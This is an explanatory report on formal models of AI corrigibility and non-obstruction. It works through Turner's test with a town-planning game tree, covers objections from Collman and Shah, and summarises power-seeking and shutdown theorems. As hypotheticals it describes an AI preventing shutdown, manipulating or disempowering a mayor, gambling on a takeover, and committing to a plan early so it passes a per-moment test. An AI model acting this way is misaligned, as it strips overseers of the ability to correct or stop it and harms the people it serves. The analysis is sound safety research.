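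Whether a theorem applies to an AI can depend on whether the payoffs on the leaves reflect only results or also the AI's actions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an AI that can influence whether someone presses its off button. One assumption is that the AI is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did to the button. Together with Thornley's other assumptions, this implies that an AI that prefers the button unpressed will reliably prevent it from being pressed. The theorem would not apply to an AI whose payoffs also penalised tampering with the button.

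But payoffs that depend on history also allow awkward goals. One is "no AI is ever activated", which scores 1 on the two leaves after "off" and 0 on the other seven. Switching on any AI lowers the mayor's attainable utility for this goal from 1 to 0, however helpful the AI is. Turner therefore restricts *S* to goals that "aren't silly". He also describes an AI that people can correct for any purpose except torture, and he doesn't count its refusal to help torturers as a fault.

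Deciding which goals to exclude is a value judgement, and it can favour the AI. Adding a goal to *S* can only make the test harder to pass, so a developer who wants a good result has a reason to keep the set small. Some residents may have serious reasons for not wanting a machine to plan their town, and calling their goal silly doesn't address those reasons. It seems best to list the excluded goals alongside the result.

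### People without a single payoff function

Turner also admits that it is unrealistic to assume a person has a payoff function, but he wanted to understand the simple case first. One problem is that people change their minds. The mayor might want a park when she switches the AI on and a hospital by the time she builds. The modeller must then decide which goal's payoffs to use. If the AI talked her into the change, its influence would look harmless under the payoffs for her later goal but harmful under those for her earlier one. Heitzig and Potham give changing goals as one reason to measure how well people could achieve many possible goals, without trying to learn the one they have now.

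Even a stable goal is hard to infer from behaviour. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) points out that choices between pairs of options reveal the order of the payoffs but not their sizes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds that the payoff function closest to what a person seems to pursue may miss part of what she wants. An AI that resists shutdown to raise those payoffs could then be working against her.

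A person may also have no preference between two outcomes without finding them equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. If preferences are simply choices, they must, because a person who has to choose will choose something, but if preferences are judgements about what is better, a person may have no such judgement.

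Economists represent such incomplete preferences with several payoff functions. *A set optimization approach to zero-sum matrix games with multi-dimensional payoffs* (2017) applies this approach to games. Suppose the mayor cares about education and health and can't weigh one against the other. The modeller can give her both the school goal and the hospital goal, and count one building as better only if it scores higher on both. A school scores (10, 5), a hospital (5, 10) and a park (3, 4). She would reject the park, but she has no preference between the other two.

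This changes the comparison between "on" and "off". An AI might win the hospital money on condition that nobody builds a school on the plot. The mayor then builds a hospital, whereas with the AI off she would build a school. Neither result is better by her standards. If the modeller treats her two payoff functions as separate goals in *S*, the AI obstructs the school goal, because the payoff for that goal falls from 10 to 5. Under a looser rule, an AI would fail only if both payoffs fell, so this one would pass.

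The looser rule can fail if the modeller applies it to one AI move at a time. If the AI later swaps the hospital for a smaller school that scores (9, 4), neither swap lowers both numbers, but together they take the mayor from (10, 5) to a lower score on both. Comparing the result with "off" would show the loss, so keeping that comparison is safer than relying on checks of each step.

Predicting play also gets harder. *Acyclicity of Preferences, Nash Equilibria, and Subgame Perfect Equilibria* (2007) reports a 2003 finding that backward induction may fail to produce a Nash equilibrium when players have several criteria they can't trade off, although such games do have equilibria. Modellers can get round this by filling in the missing preferences in every reasonable way and solving the tree for each. If the mayor puts weight *w* on the school goal and 1 − *w* on the hospital goal, a school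 is worth 5 + 5*w* and a hospital 10 − 5*w*. She builds the school when *w* is above one half and the hospital when it is below, and no weight makes her choose the park. The economist Sophie Bade proved that modellers can describe the Nash equilibria of a game with incomplete preferences using games with complete ones, a result that *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories* (2017) extends. Her result concerns games in table form, so it doesn't by itself repair backward induction.

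An AI that learns from people's choices faces a similar problem. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Benavoli and colleagues show that people who can't compare the options but must pick one may choose differently on different days, and that the AI will mistake this for irrationality. They propose letting people keep more than one option. In a simulation with 60 options and 100 such choices, their method recovered both of a person's hidden payoff functions, up to order-preserving changes of scale.

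### Giving the AI a policy, a goal or the person's goal

The mayor's side of the tree is now complete. The modeller can describe the AI in one of three ways, each of which needs different information.

| Model of the AI | What the modeller must supply | Town example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | What the AI does at each of its decision points | It always applies for the hospital money |
| Its own payoff function | A number for the AI at every leaf | It has the computing goal |
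| The person's payoff function, which it doesn't know | Possible goals and their probabilities | It wants whatever the mayor wants |

Turner uses a fixed policy, which is enough to calculate attainable utility. An AI with its own payoff function is a full player, so the modeller can solve for its moves. If it has the computing goal, it signs the data centre contract, because a payoff of 10 is more than it could get from any building the mayor might choose. The AI that Heitzig and Potham design is also a full player, although its payoff measures how much people can achieve. It holds no beliefs about what they want.

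In the remaining model, the AI gets the same payoffs as the mayor but doesn't know which numbers are on the leaves. The economist John Harsanyi's solution to this kind of uncertainty was to add a chance move at the top of the tree. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) use this method in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* to model a robot that can act, shut itself down or let a person decide. The chance move determines how good the robot's action would be for the person. Only the person sees the result, but both know the probabilities.

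For the town, chance draws one of the four goals, and a copy of the whole tree follows each:

```
chance --- park goal -------- mayor --- on --- AI
   |------ school goal ------ mayor --- on --- AI
   |------ hospital goal ---- mayor --- on --- AI
   |------ computing goal --- mayor --- on --- AI
```

The diagram leaves out the "off" branches and everything below the AI. The full tree has 36 leaves, nine for each goal, and at each leaf the AI gets the same payoff as the mayor. The AI's four decision points form one information set. Being switched on can give the AI evidence about the mayor's goal. If a mayor with the park goal would have left it off, the AI can rule that goal out once it is running.

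Turner's set *S* has no probabilities, and his test checks each goal separately. Harsanyi's device gives each goal a probability, and the AI averages over the goals, so the assumption about scale matters again. Multiplying only the computing goal's payoffs by ten wouldn't change what any mayor does, but it could lead the AI to sign the contract.

Wängberg and colleagues model human error with a second chance move, which decides whether the person picks the better option or the worse one, as if she sometimes had the opposite goal. Benavoli and colleagues call this unrealistic and object that the robot never learns from the person's choices. In their version, chance draws both her tastes and the random errors in her judgement. She then makes some choices, which the robot observes and uses to update its beliefs before it acts.

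## Testing whether the AI obstructs people

The modeller now has a number on every leaf and a policy for each side, which is enough to test whether switching the AI on leaves the mayor worse off. Turner calls an AI non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals *S* if this holds for every goal *P* in *S*:

*V*(on | *P*, pol(*P*), π) ≥ *V*(off | *P*, pol(*P*), π)

The AI passes if, whichever of those goals the mayor has, she can expect to achieve at least as much with the AI on as with it off. *V*(on) and *V*(off) stand for what she can expect in each case. The AI fails if *V*(on) is lower than *V*(off) for even one goal in *S*, although Turner would ignore a tiny decrease, because otherwise the AI's electricity bill might be enough to fail it.

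For the town, suppose the AI always makes the same one of its four moves, and the mayor then picks the best building still open to her. Her attainable utilities are:

| Goal | Off | AI hands over | AI empowers | AI disempowers | AI takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| School | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Hospital | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Computing | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
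| Average | 6.75 | 6.75 | 8.25 | 5.25 | 2.5 |

The AI that hands over control and the AI that empowers the mayor both pass the test. The disempowering AI fails only on the park goal, where the mayor's value drops from 10 to 4. The takeover fails on three goals, even though it gives a mayor with the computing goal far more than she could get by herself.

Turner defines the AI's impact on a goal as *V*(on) − *V*(off). In the order of the table, empowering has impacts of 0, 0, +5 and +1, and taking over has −10, −10, −5 and +8. Handing over has an impact of 0 on every goal. A device that did nothing when switched on would also have an impact of 0 on every goal, so an AI can pass the test without doing anything.

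The thing being tested doesn't need to have aims or be an AI. Turner notes that the definition also covers simple software tools and hiring decisions, so the council could run the same comparison before appointing a head of planning. His own examples use the goals of painting cars green, hoarding pebbles and eating cake. A calculator is non-obstructive for these goals, and in 2020 he thought the same of the AI systems of the day. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips is highly obstructive. A dictator AI obstructs most goals even if its values match the ones people had at the start.

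### Grades of alignment

Non-obstruction is one of five grades Turner uses to rate an AI's effect on a single goal. He calls them grades of "impact alignment" because they depend on what the AI causes, regardless of what it was trying to do.

| Grade for goal *P* | Condition |
|---|---|
| Maximally aligned | No AI policy would give a higher *V*(on) |
| Aligned | *V*(on) is higher than *V*(off) |
| Non-obstructive | *V*(on) is at least as high as *V*(off) |
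| Unaligned | *V*(on) is lower than *V*(off) |
| Maximally unaligned | No AI policy would give a lower *V*(on) |

The grades can overlap. An AI that hands over control leaves the computing goal at 2, the same as "off", so it is non-obstructive for that goal. It is also maximally unaligned with the goal, because none of the AI's four moves would leave it below 2. If the modeller added a fifth move that contaminated the plot and left every goal at 0, an AI that hands over control would no longer count as maximally unaligned, even though it would do exactly the same for the mayor. The top and bottom grades therefore depend on which moves the modeller has listed. The middle three depend only on the comparison with "off", so they are safer to report.

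### What the average hides

The last row of the first table shows the mayor's power, which is her attainable utility averaged over the four goals with equal weights. If an AI obstructs no goal in *S*, it can't lower her power, whatever weights the modeller puts on those goals. Turner infers that an AI that obstructs no goal in a broad enough set probably isn't catastrophic. He bases this on his conjecture that AI catastrophes tend to come from systems that take power from people.

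The reverse doesn't hold, because power can rise while somebody loses badly. One example is the AI that wins the hospital money on condition that nobody builds a school. The mayor can then choose a park or a hospital, and her attainable utilities are 10, 5, 10 and 3. The average rises from 6.75 to 7, but a mayor with the school goal gets half what she would have had.

An average also doesn't show how losses are spread across goals. In the town, disempowering the mayor causes an average loss of 1.5, but the loss is 6 for one goal and zero for the other three. The average would be the same if the loss were 1.5 for every goal.

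Changing the weights can reverse the result. If the computing goal has a probability above about 51% and the other three are equally likely, a takeover gives the mayor more average power than leaving the AI off. Multiplying the computing goal's payoffs by ten also reverses the result, with the takeover averaging 25 and "off" averaging 11.25.

The goal-by-goal test has neither problem, but its result depends on which goals are in *S*. If *S* leaves out the park goal, the AI that gets permission only for a school counts as non-obstructive.

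### The landscape and its spikes

Turner calls the attainable utilities for all the goals taken together the attainable-utility landscape. He draws it as a graph with the goals along the bottom, and the height of the line above each goal is what a person can expect if that is her goal. One line shows the landscape with the AI off and another with it on. The town has only four goals, so bars will do:

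```
goal         AI off         AI takes over
park         ##########
school       ##########
hospital     #####
computing    ##             ##########
```

The takeover produces what Turner calls a spike, a high value for a narrow group of goals and very little for the rest. His standard example is the paperclip maximiser, whose landscape is near zero everywhere except at paperclips. He suspects that most policies that maximise a reward perfectly would look like this, though whether a given AI would choose such a policy depends on its own goals. If so, designers have very little room for error, because the spike must be at the thing people want, and it must be in what people can attain rather than what the AI can.

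The paperclip maximiser is a problem because its landscape drops everywhere outside the peak. The peak itself does no harm. Turner also sketches an AI that is especially good at helping people paint things blue, gathers resources for many other purposes and refuses to help with torture. Its landscape is above the "off" line almost everywhere, with a peak at blue paint and a trough at torture.

He then interprets several research programmes as ways of avoiding that drop, including corrigibility and the low-impact methods that penalise side effects. Another is "mild optimisation", building an AI that doesn't push any objective to its limit, so it steers the future less forcefully. An AI that wants to help would also avoid spikes for that reason.

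Whether a landscape looks "flat" depends partly on the scale used for each goal, which is a convention. Turner suggests the area between the lines as a measure of total impact, but this area ignores direction, so the average gap is 1.5 whether the AI empowers the mayor or disempowers her.

### Why the donuts AI always obstructs somebody

In the donuts tree, *V*(off) is the person's payoff from whichever of donuts and dogs they prefer, and *V*(on) is their payoff from whatever the AI picks. If the AI picks pancakes, it obstructs everyone who prefers donuts or dogs to pancakes. If it picks donuts or dogs, it obstructs everyone who prefers the other. Turner concedes that the tree isn't really fair to the AI, because it can't avoid obstructing somebody.

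The same argument works for the town. Only a park is worth 10 under the park goal, and only a school is worth 10 under the school goal. With the AI off, a mayor with either goal gets her 10, so an AI that produces the same building whatever the mayor does must obstruct a mayor with at least one of the goals. To pass the test, an AI with a fixed policy has to let mayors with different goals end up with different buildings. Turner hoped for general theorems of this kind, which would show that non-obstruction is impossible for most goals unless certain conditions hold.

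According to Turner, an AI would do best across all the goals if it took the best action for whatever goal the person states. Every goal in the town would then score 10. In practice, he expects a trade-off between how many goals an AI can serve and how well it serves them. An AI that serves every goal also serves terrible ones, though in 2020 he was more worried about accidents than misuse.

Leaving the mayor a choice of buildings is different from letting her correct the AI. An AI could win the hospital money, leave the decision to her and still have no working off switch, so it would pass the test without being corrigible. Turner's stranger example is an AI that hides, returns the little energy it uses and destroys itself once people have built a friendly AI.

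He still recommends building an AI that people can correct, because nobody who switches on a real system can be sure beforehand of the numbers that a diagram takes as given. If those numbers turn out to be wrong, correction gives people a way to recover. Carey and Everitt later proved that, for shutdown requests, the two properties are closely linked as long as people monitor the AI properly.

### Repeating the test after the switch

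*V*(on) averages over every outcome after the switch, so a gain in one branch can offset a loss in another. Suppose the AI applies for the hospital money, which it has a 60% chance of getting, and signs the data centre contract if the application fails. For the hospital goal, *V*(on) is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 and *V*(off) is 5, so the AI passes.

Just after the town has been refused the money, the mayor would build a school, worth 5 to her, if somebody switched the AI off, but she gets 0 if it carries on. The modeller can detect this loss by repeating the comparison at each later point in the "on" branch, with "off" now meaning that the AI stops at that point.

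In this case, checking the park and school goals would have revealed the problem at the start. Both are already at 10 with the AI off, so no gain can offset the risk, and both fall to 6 with it on. A test at the start can miss later harm only for goals that the AI also has some chance of improving. That may be most goals in real life, since people rarely have everything they want.

However, the later comparisons can't replace the one made when the AI is switched on. On the podcast AXRP (2021), host Daniel Filan asked Turner about Victoria Krakovna's example of a robot that opens the door of a house on its way out. If the robot doesn't shut the door, the wind will blow in and break a vase. Once the door is open, stopping and walking away have the same result, so a robot that walks away passes the later comparison. Comparing it with a robot that nobody switched on shows that it caused the damage.

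Turner replied that the purpose of a step-by-step baseline is to include people's reactions to what an AI does. But it treats the wind the same way as a person who steps in to correct the AI, and he didn't yet know of a cleaner way to separate them. His best account of a good "do nothing" option was that it keeps the important options open, though he thought this was incomplete.

### How manipulation shows up

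Turner describes a shopping assistant whose users all buy blue shoes, even though every shoe in the shop remains on sale. Suppose each customer wants red, black or blue shoes, and gets a payoff of 10 for buying the colour she wants and 0 for any other. Without the assistant, all customers buy the colour they want and get 10, but with it, those who want red or black get 0 and only those who want blue still get 10. Turner considers a policy manipulative if it reliably steers people into a particular action whatever they wanted beforehand. Such steering lowers attainable utility for most of the goals it overrides.

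The planning AI that talks every mayor into a park works the same way. The mayor's attainable utilities are 10, 3, 4 and 1, compared with 10, 10, 5 and 2 when the AI is off, so the AI obstructs three of the four goals. The numbers would be the same if the AI built the park itself. Turner accepts this because, in his view, people should care about how an AI affects their ability to get what they want, and its method matters only insofar as it changes that ability.

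For this to work, the modeller must use the goal the mayor had before the persuasion. Even then, the test catches only manipulation that leaves somebody worse off. Suppose *S* contains just the hospital and computing goals, and the AI talks every mayor into a hospital. The hospital goal goes from 5 to 10 and the computing goal from 2 to 3, so the AI passes, though some people would still object to being steered. Turner suspects that "unwanted manipulation" has no crisp definition and that it is better to account for it indirectly, through its effect on many possible goals. This fits an observation he credits to Stuart Armstrong, that an AI can avoid manipulation in the strongest sense only if it learns something about human values. Which kinds of persuasion help a person depends on her goal, which the AI can't see.

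### What if people do badly without the AI?

Joe Collman agreed that non-obstruction is useful if people would do moderately well at any goal without the AI, but he doubted that they would. He worried that people will become very good at reshaping the world and then pursue the wrong goal. In his example, they hastily and permanently turn the world into a utopia for lovers of 1980s hairstyles, and later regret it. On a graph of how well people would do at each goal, the "off" line, which shows results without the AI, would then spike at that one goal.

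Suppose a much-praised report has wrongly persuaded everybody in the town that a park will best serve whatever they want from the plot. With the AI off, all four mayors build a park, quickly and well. An AI could point out the mistake, but checking its claim would delay the work and lower the value of the outcome by 0.1 for a mayor who really does want a park.

| Goal | AI off | AI points out the mistake | Impact |
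|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 10 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| School | 3 | 10 | +7 |
| Hospital | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Computing | 1 | 2 | +1 |

This AI is obstructive by the strict test because it sets one goal back slightly. An AI that kept quiet and got the park finished a month early would pass. Collman objected more generally that a rule that prefers impacts of (+1, 0, 0) to (−1, +10, +10) is likely to cause problems, almost regardless of the baseline.

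He thought the test could lead an AI to do more than stay silent. Suppose designers require an AI to pass the test at every moment, and the AI predicts that the mayor will soon see through the report. She will then want to give up a little of the park goal for the sake of the others, and the AI would not be allowed to help with that. Because it expects her to change her mind, the AI would commit the town to a park while she is still set on one. It would then pass the test, since switching it off would not have served any goal better at any moment.

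Even without such scheming, the strict test can keep useful information from people. Collman imagined people who don't yet know which of two goals, *P* and *Q*, is theirs. Their current plan is ideal for *Q* but achieves only 40% of what is possible for *P*. A helpful AI would tell them about another plan that works 99% as well for *Q* and far better for *P*, and they would be glad to hear of it. An AI bound by the strict test couldn't mention it, because they would then do 1% worse at *Q*.

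One fix Collman tried was to change the baseline so that "off" means what people would achieve without the AI if they knew everything it knows. In the town, *V*(off) then goes back to 10, 10, 5 and 2, and the AI that keeps quiet about the report fails for three goals. He came to doubt this fix too, because it assumes people know more than they do.

He also proposed dropping the goal-by-goal rule and maximising the total over all the goals in *S*. That favours the AI that points out the mistake, whose average is 6.725 against 4.5 for "off". He later said this missed the point, because the result looks nothing like corrigibility. Using the total also brings back the problem of scale, which can make a takeover score highest.

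### Turner's replies

Turner disputed that the "off" line is spiky. Each point on it comes from a separate hypothetical case in which the person has that goal and tries her hardest to achieve it. He found it a little weird that people would end up with the same hairstyle utopia whatever they valued. He expected that people pursuing one goal could mostly copy the strategies that work for another (the strategy-stealing assumption). Collman answered that his graph exaggerated. He thought it more likely that goals fall into many small groups, and that people mistake one goal for another within the same group. For the line to be flat, all those mistakes would have to be about equally harmful, which he saw no reason to expect.

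Turner and Collman disagreed about pol, the rule for what people would do. Turner treated people as reasonably competent at pursuing whichever goal they have, while Collman thought people's serious mistakes were the reason to worry about AI. Turner said the disagreement wasn't crucial for him.

His main reply was that non-obstruction is a way of thinking about why people want corrigible AI. He never proposed building it into an AI as a constraint, and he compared using it that way to treating Kepler's laws as a method for getting to the moon. He agreed that people should hope for more than non-obstruction, and thought that broadly empowering them was one of the simplest ways to get it. For instance, an AI that gives someone a lot of money and then shuts itself off can help her whether she has a particular goal or the opposite one.

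Turner's design rule, attainable utility preservation, measures changes in the AI's own abilities rather than in people's. As he explained on AXRP, the designer gives the AI a partial goal, such as crossing a room, and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals, which were random in the first experiments. One AI had to get past a box, and the penalty gave it a reason to take a slightly longer path instead of pushing the box irreversibly into a corner. The rule uses the AI's abilities because designers know what actions the AI can take, while nobody knows how to list everything a person can do. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adapts this penalty as one of its design's five components, alongside deference, access to the off switch, truthfulness and a limited reward for the task. By 2021 Turner had become less hopeful about limiting the impact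 of very capable AI this way, partly because competing firms would be tempted to relax the limit.

Turner's reply answers the worry about an AI that locks in a mistake, because that behaviour arises only if designers build the test into the AI. But an outside observer who applied the strict test to the town would still classify the AI that exposed the false report as obstructive and the one that kept quiet as harmless.

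### Does a 2% margin help?

Collman accepted Turner's suggestion that a small margin would deal with the likely cases. With that margin, the AI must give at least 98% of *V*(off) for every goal in *S*. Collman's main example was a long period of reflection before people commit to anything. He judged that a few thousand years of reflection might sacrifice quite a lot of value, but less than 2% under likely conditions.

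The numbers for the town are less reassuring. For each AI, the table gives the goal that does worst compared with "off". The first two rows use the "off" branch with the false report.

| AI | Worst *V*(on) as a share of *V*(off) | Strict test | 98% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the mistake, costing the park goal 0.1 | 99% | fails | passes |
| Points out the mistake, costing the park goal 1 | 90% | fails | fails |
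| Wins the hospital money but rules out a school | 50% | fails | fails |
| Disempowers | 40% | fails | fails |
| Hands over control, with a 2% chance of taking over instead | 98% | fails | passes |

With the margin, the first AI passes the test, and so would the AI that tells people about the plan that is 99% as good for *Q*. The AI in the second row still fails, although the school goal there gains 7. Impacts of (−1, +10, +10) don't always pass either, because a loss of 1 is within the margin only if *V*(off) for that goal is at least 50.

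The most troubling AI, in the last row, behaves perfectly 98% of the time and signs the data centre contract the other 2%. The park goal gets 0.98 × 10 = 9.8, which is exactly enough to pass. The school and hospital goals also come out at 98%, and the computing goal gains. So a margin that allows small losses also allows a small chance of losing everything. Repeating the test further down the tree would catch this AI, because when it is about to sign, the park goal gets 0 if the AI keeps running and 10 if it is stopped. Anyone who uses the margin should therefore also repeat the test.

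Small losses can also add up. Suppose the town installs one AI system after another, and each reduces the value people achieve on some goal by 2% compared with the world its predecessors left. Each system passes the test, but after 35 of them more than half of that value is gone. Turner described much the same process with programs that maximise clicks on advertisements. Each one slightly worsens what people can achieve, until a weak but friendly AI that barely helps counts as non-obstructive. He proposed comparing each system with conditions before the first one arrived, such as those of the early 21st century.

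The percentage test also depends on where a payoff function's zero is set, and that choice is arbitrary. An AI that lowers the park goal's value from 10 to 9.75 keeps 97.5% of it and fails the 98% test. Adding 10 to all of that goal's payoffs doesn't change the goal, but the AI now lowers the value from 20 to 19.75, keeps 98.75% and passes. If *V*(off) is negative, even an AI that changes nothing fails. For example, when *V*(off) is −5, the AI must keep the value at or above 98% of that, which is −4.9, but the value stays at −5.

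A better test would allow a loss of 2% of the difference in value between the goal's best and worst leaves, which is 0.2 for the park goal on its original scale. Rescaling the goal then wouldn't change the verdict. But adding one terrible leaf to the tree would increase the allowed loss, so the modeller has to fix the list of leaves first. Collman wanted a formula that would give the right margin for any set of goals but didn't see how to find one.

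### Is "no worse off" enough?

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the essay's standard was too low, and would rather have an AI that is good whatever people's goals are than one that is merely not bad. Where designers can't build such an AI, he preferred to speak of preserving people's option value, meaning their ability to decide later what they want. An AI with good intentions works out what someone wants and tries to bring it about, so it should make that person's life better, while a non-obstructive AI need only leave it no worse. In the town, a well-intentioned AI would win the hospital money if it could, but an AI can count as non-obstructive just by handing over control.

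Turner hadn't meant to deny this, and replied that his essay already treated good intentions as the stronger property. Shah then made the same claim about corrigibility. He argued that if an AI moves slowly enough, people can keep correcting it until it actively helps them, and they end up better off than with it switched off. He cited a proof that, in one formal model of a misaligned AI, people are guaranteed to gain if the AI moves slowly, they can correct it and they use the right strategy. Turner accepted that something like this might hold more widely, but he wanted to know what else it required, such as how capable the people must be and which goals it covers.

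Shah's second objection was that the landscape helps mainly if AI goes wrong by maximising the wrong reward function. In that case spikes are the central danger, and it makes sense to work on low impact, mild optimisation and corrigibility to avoid them. Shah didn't much like this picture of how AI goes wrong, though he thought he was probably in the minority. Turner pointed out that his analysis works out the consequences of any policy, so the AI needn't be maximising anything. Shah agreed that the analysis wasn't wrong in other cases, but he didn't expect it to be very useful there.

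The test works on any policy, including that of a careless or confused AI. But the advice to look for spikes assumes that the typical failure looks like the takeover column of the town's table. An AI that gave every mayor slightly bad planning advice would lower the whole landscape a little without producing a spike.

Shah also valued good intentions because they might carry over across environments. *V*(on) and *V*(off) belong to a particular tree, so an AI that passed the test may behave badly in a branch the modeller left out. An AI that was trying to help would presumably keep trying there. Turner agreed, and added that he didn't usually picture the risk as a reward maximiser either. He more often pictured a trained system doing harm for various reasons, including a badly specified goal. On AXRP the following year, he said that maximising an objective seemed an unnatural way to think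 about producing the kind of AI people want.

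## Predicting the moves of an AI with goals of its own

If nobody knows the AI's policy yet, the modeller can give the AI a payoff function and solve for its moves. Suppose the town's planning AI has the computing goal, so a data centre is worth 10 to it, a hospital 3, a school 2 and a park 1. Suppose also that it knows the mayor's goal.

The mayor moves last and builds the best of the buildings still open to her. The AI can therefore work out where each of its own moves leads and what that result is worth to it:

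| Mayor's goal | AI empowers | AI hands over | AI disempowers | AI takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | park, 1 | park, 1 | school, 2 | data centre, 10 |
| School | school, 2 | school, 2 | school, 2 | data centre, 10 |
| Hospital | hospital, 3 | school, 2 | school, 2 | data centre, 10 |
| Computing | hospital, 3 | school, 2 | school, 2 | data centre, 10 |

If the AI can sign the data centre contract, it does so whatever the mayor wants. If the council stops it from signing contracts, the AI disempowers a mayor who wants a park, because it values a school at 2 and a park at only 1. It wins the outside money for a mayor who wants a hospital, because it values a hospital at 3 and the school she would otherwise build at 2. It also wins the money for a mayor with the computing goal. If the mayor wants a school, the AI is indifferent, since its three remaining moves all end in a school.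 A council that had tried the AI only with mayors who wanted hospitals would probably conclude that it empowers people.

The mayor can predict all this before she touches the switch. Her own payoffs are:

| Mayor's goal | Off | On, AI can take over | On, AI can't take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| School | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Hospital | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Computing | 2 | 10 | 3 |

When a takeover is possible, only a mayor with the computing goal switches the AI on. When it isn't, a mayor with the hospital goal also switches it on, a mayor with the park goal still leaves it off, and a mayor with the school goal has no reason to prefer either option.

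The AI may not know the mayor's goal. Compared with disempowering her, empowering her lowers the AI's payoff by 1 if she wants a park, raises it by 1 if she has the hospital or computing goal, and makes no difference if she wants a school. The AI therefore empowers her whenever the hospital and computing goals together are more likely than the park goal. If all four goals are equally likely, a mayor who wants a park gets one because the AI can't tell her apart from the others.

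A takeover could also fail. Suppose the town then shuts the AI down and the mayor chooses between the park and the school. If she has the hospital goal, she builds a school, so an attempt that works with probability *q* is worth 10*q* + 2(1 − *q*) to the AI. This exceeds the 3 it gets by cooperating when *q* is above one in eight. If the mayor has the park goal, *q* only has to be above one in nine. The AI gambles on such poor odds because it has little to lose. If it valued a hospital at 9 instead of 3, it would need a chance of success above seven in eight. Predicting such a gamble requires knowing how large the AI's payoffs are, and nobody is likely to know that.

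### When the AI's goal is random

The computing goal is only one guess about what an AI might want. Another approach is to draw the AI's payoffs at random and calculate how often it would want to keep control. The next two calculations are original to this report, not published results.

Suppose a game can end in *n* ways, and the AI's payoffs for them are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so ties don't occur. The AI can choose the outcome itself, or it can hand over control and accept the person's choice, which doesn't depend on the AI's payoffs. Keeping control is better for the AI unless the person picks the AI's favourite outcome. Each outcome is equally likely to be the favourite, so the person picks it with probability 1/*n*, and keeping control is better with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*. For the town's four outcomes, that is 75%.

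Keeping control usually costs something. Let the payoffs be uniform between 0 and 1, and let keeping control cost the AI 0.3. If the person's pick is worth *x* to the AI, keeping control pays only if at least one of the other three outcomes is worth more than *x* + 0.3. The chance that all three fall short is (*x* + 0.3)³. For *x* above 0.7 they always do, because no payoff exceeds 1. Averaging over the remaining values of *x* gives:

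∫ [1 − (*x* + 0.3)³] d*x*, from 0 to 0.7 = 0.7 − (1 − 0.3⁴)/4 ≈ 0.45

So the figure falls from 75% to about 45%. For *n* outcomes and a penalty *c*, the same steps give (1 − *c*) − (1 − *cⁿ*)/*n*. With a penalty of 0.3, this stays below 70% for any number of outcomes. The best of four such payoffs averages 0.8 and a random one averages 0.5, so a penalty of 0.3 also cancels the AI's average gain from choosing for itself.

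Both results depend heavily on the person's pick being unrelated to what the AI wants. If the person picks the AI's favourite half the time and otherwise picks at random, the 75% drops to 37.5%, even when keeping control carries no penalty. An AI has no reason to keep control if it shares the person's payoffs and knows that she chooses well, but it always has a reason if the two want opposite things.

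### The power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves similar results without requiring independent random payoffs. The setting is a Markov decision process, in which a single agent moves from state to state and collects a reward in each. A discount factor, γ, sets how much the agent values a reward that comes one step later, so an agent with γ near 1 is patient and one with γ near 0 gives little weight to anything beyond the next step.

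In the main example, the agent stands at a junction. It can shut down for good, enter a room on the left or enter one on the right, and it can't leave a room once inside. The right-hand room has two spots where the agent can stay forever. The left-hand room has one, plus a spot the agent can only pass through.

If an agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, and its rewards make shutting down better than going right, then swapping the reward for being off with the reward for one of the final positions on the right makes going right better. Every set of rewards that favours shutting down has a partner like this, so shutting down can never have a majority. Going right has the majority because it leads to two final positions. With rewards of 1, 2 and 3 for the three final positions, there are six possible arrangements, and going right is best in four of them and shutting down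 in two.

In the paper, "most reward functions" refers to this count. Turner and colleagues start from any reward function, reassign its rewards to the states in every possible way, and count each arrangement equally. Their theorems show that at least as many arrangements favour the option-preserving action as favour the alternative. When that action offers strictly more options, strictly more arrangements favour it for at least some starting reward functions. The theorems don't show that a goal developers actually produce is likely to favour that action. Turner and colleagues concede that some arrangements are probably likelier than others, since designers try to specify good rewards.

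The paper also defines the agent's power as, roughly, the reward per step that the agent could achieve from a state onwards, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent has a power of 1/2 when it is shut down, which is the average of one draw. At a spot in the right-hand room it has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The mayor's power in the town was the same type of average, but it was taken over her goals, while this one measures what the AI can get.

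The move that gains an AI more power isn't always the better choice for most goals. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking power is suboptimal under most reward functions. This can happen because they measure power as an average across goals, and a move can raise that average by helping a few goals enormously while setting many others back a little.

The theorems' scope depends on the agent's patience. Results that hold for every discount factor require the larger set of options to contain an exact copy of the smaller one, which is rare outside toy examples. The results about shutdown apply more widely, but they concern agents that maximise average reward. One example is the video game Pac-Man without its usual scoring. If the player turns left, a ghost kills it and the game ends, while turning right leaves thousands of ways to continue. Most ways of assigning rewards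 therefore favour staying alive, although hardly any of them resemble the real score.

All of this assumes a finite world that the agent sees completely, an exactly optimal policy, and nobody else making choices. The ghosts in Pac-Man are treated as part of the environment, and the mayor would be too. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, but say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone else. That gap matters because the game tree treats the AI's gain and the mayor's loss as separate questions. For example, an AI that wins money for a hospital may be adding to the mayor's options as well as its own.

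### Do the theorems predict anything?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) got a more mixed answer when he asked, in *Instrumental divergence*, which choices standard decision theory would favour if an AI's desires were drawn at random. He found biases towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve the AI's present desires, and choices that leave more options open later.

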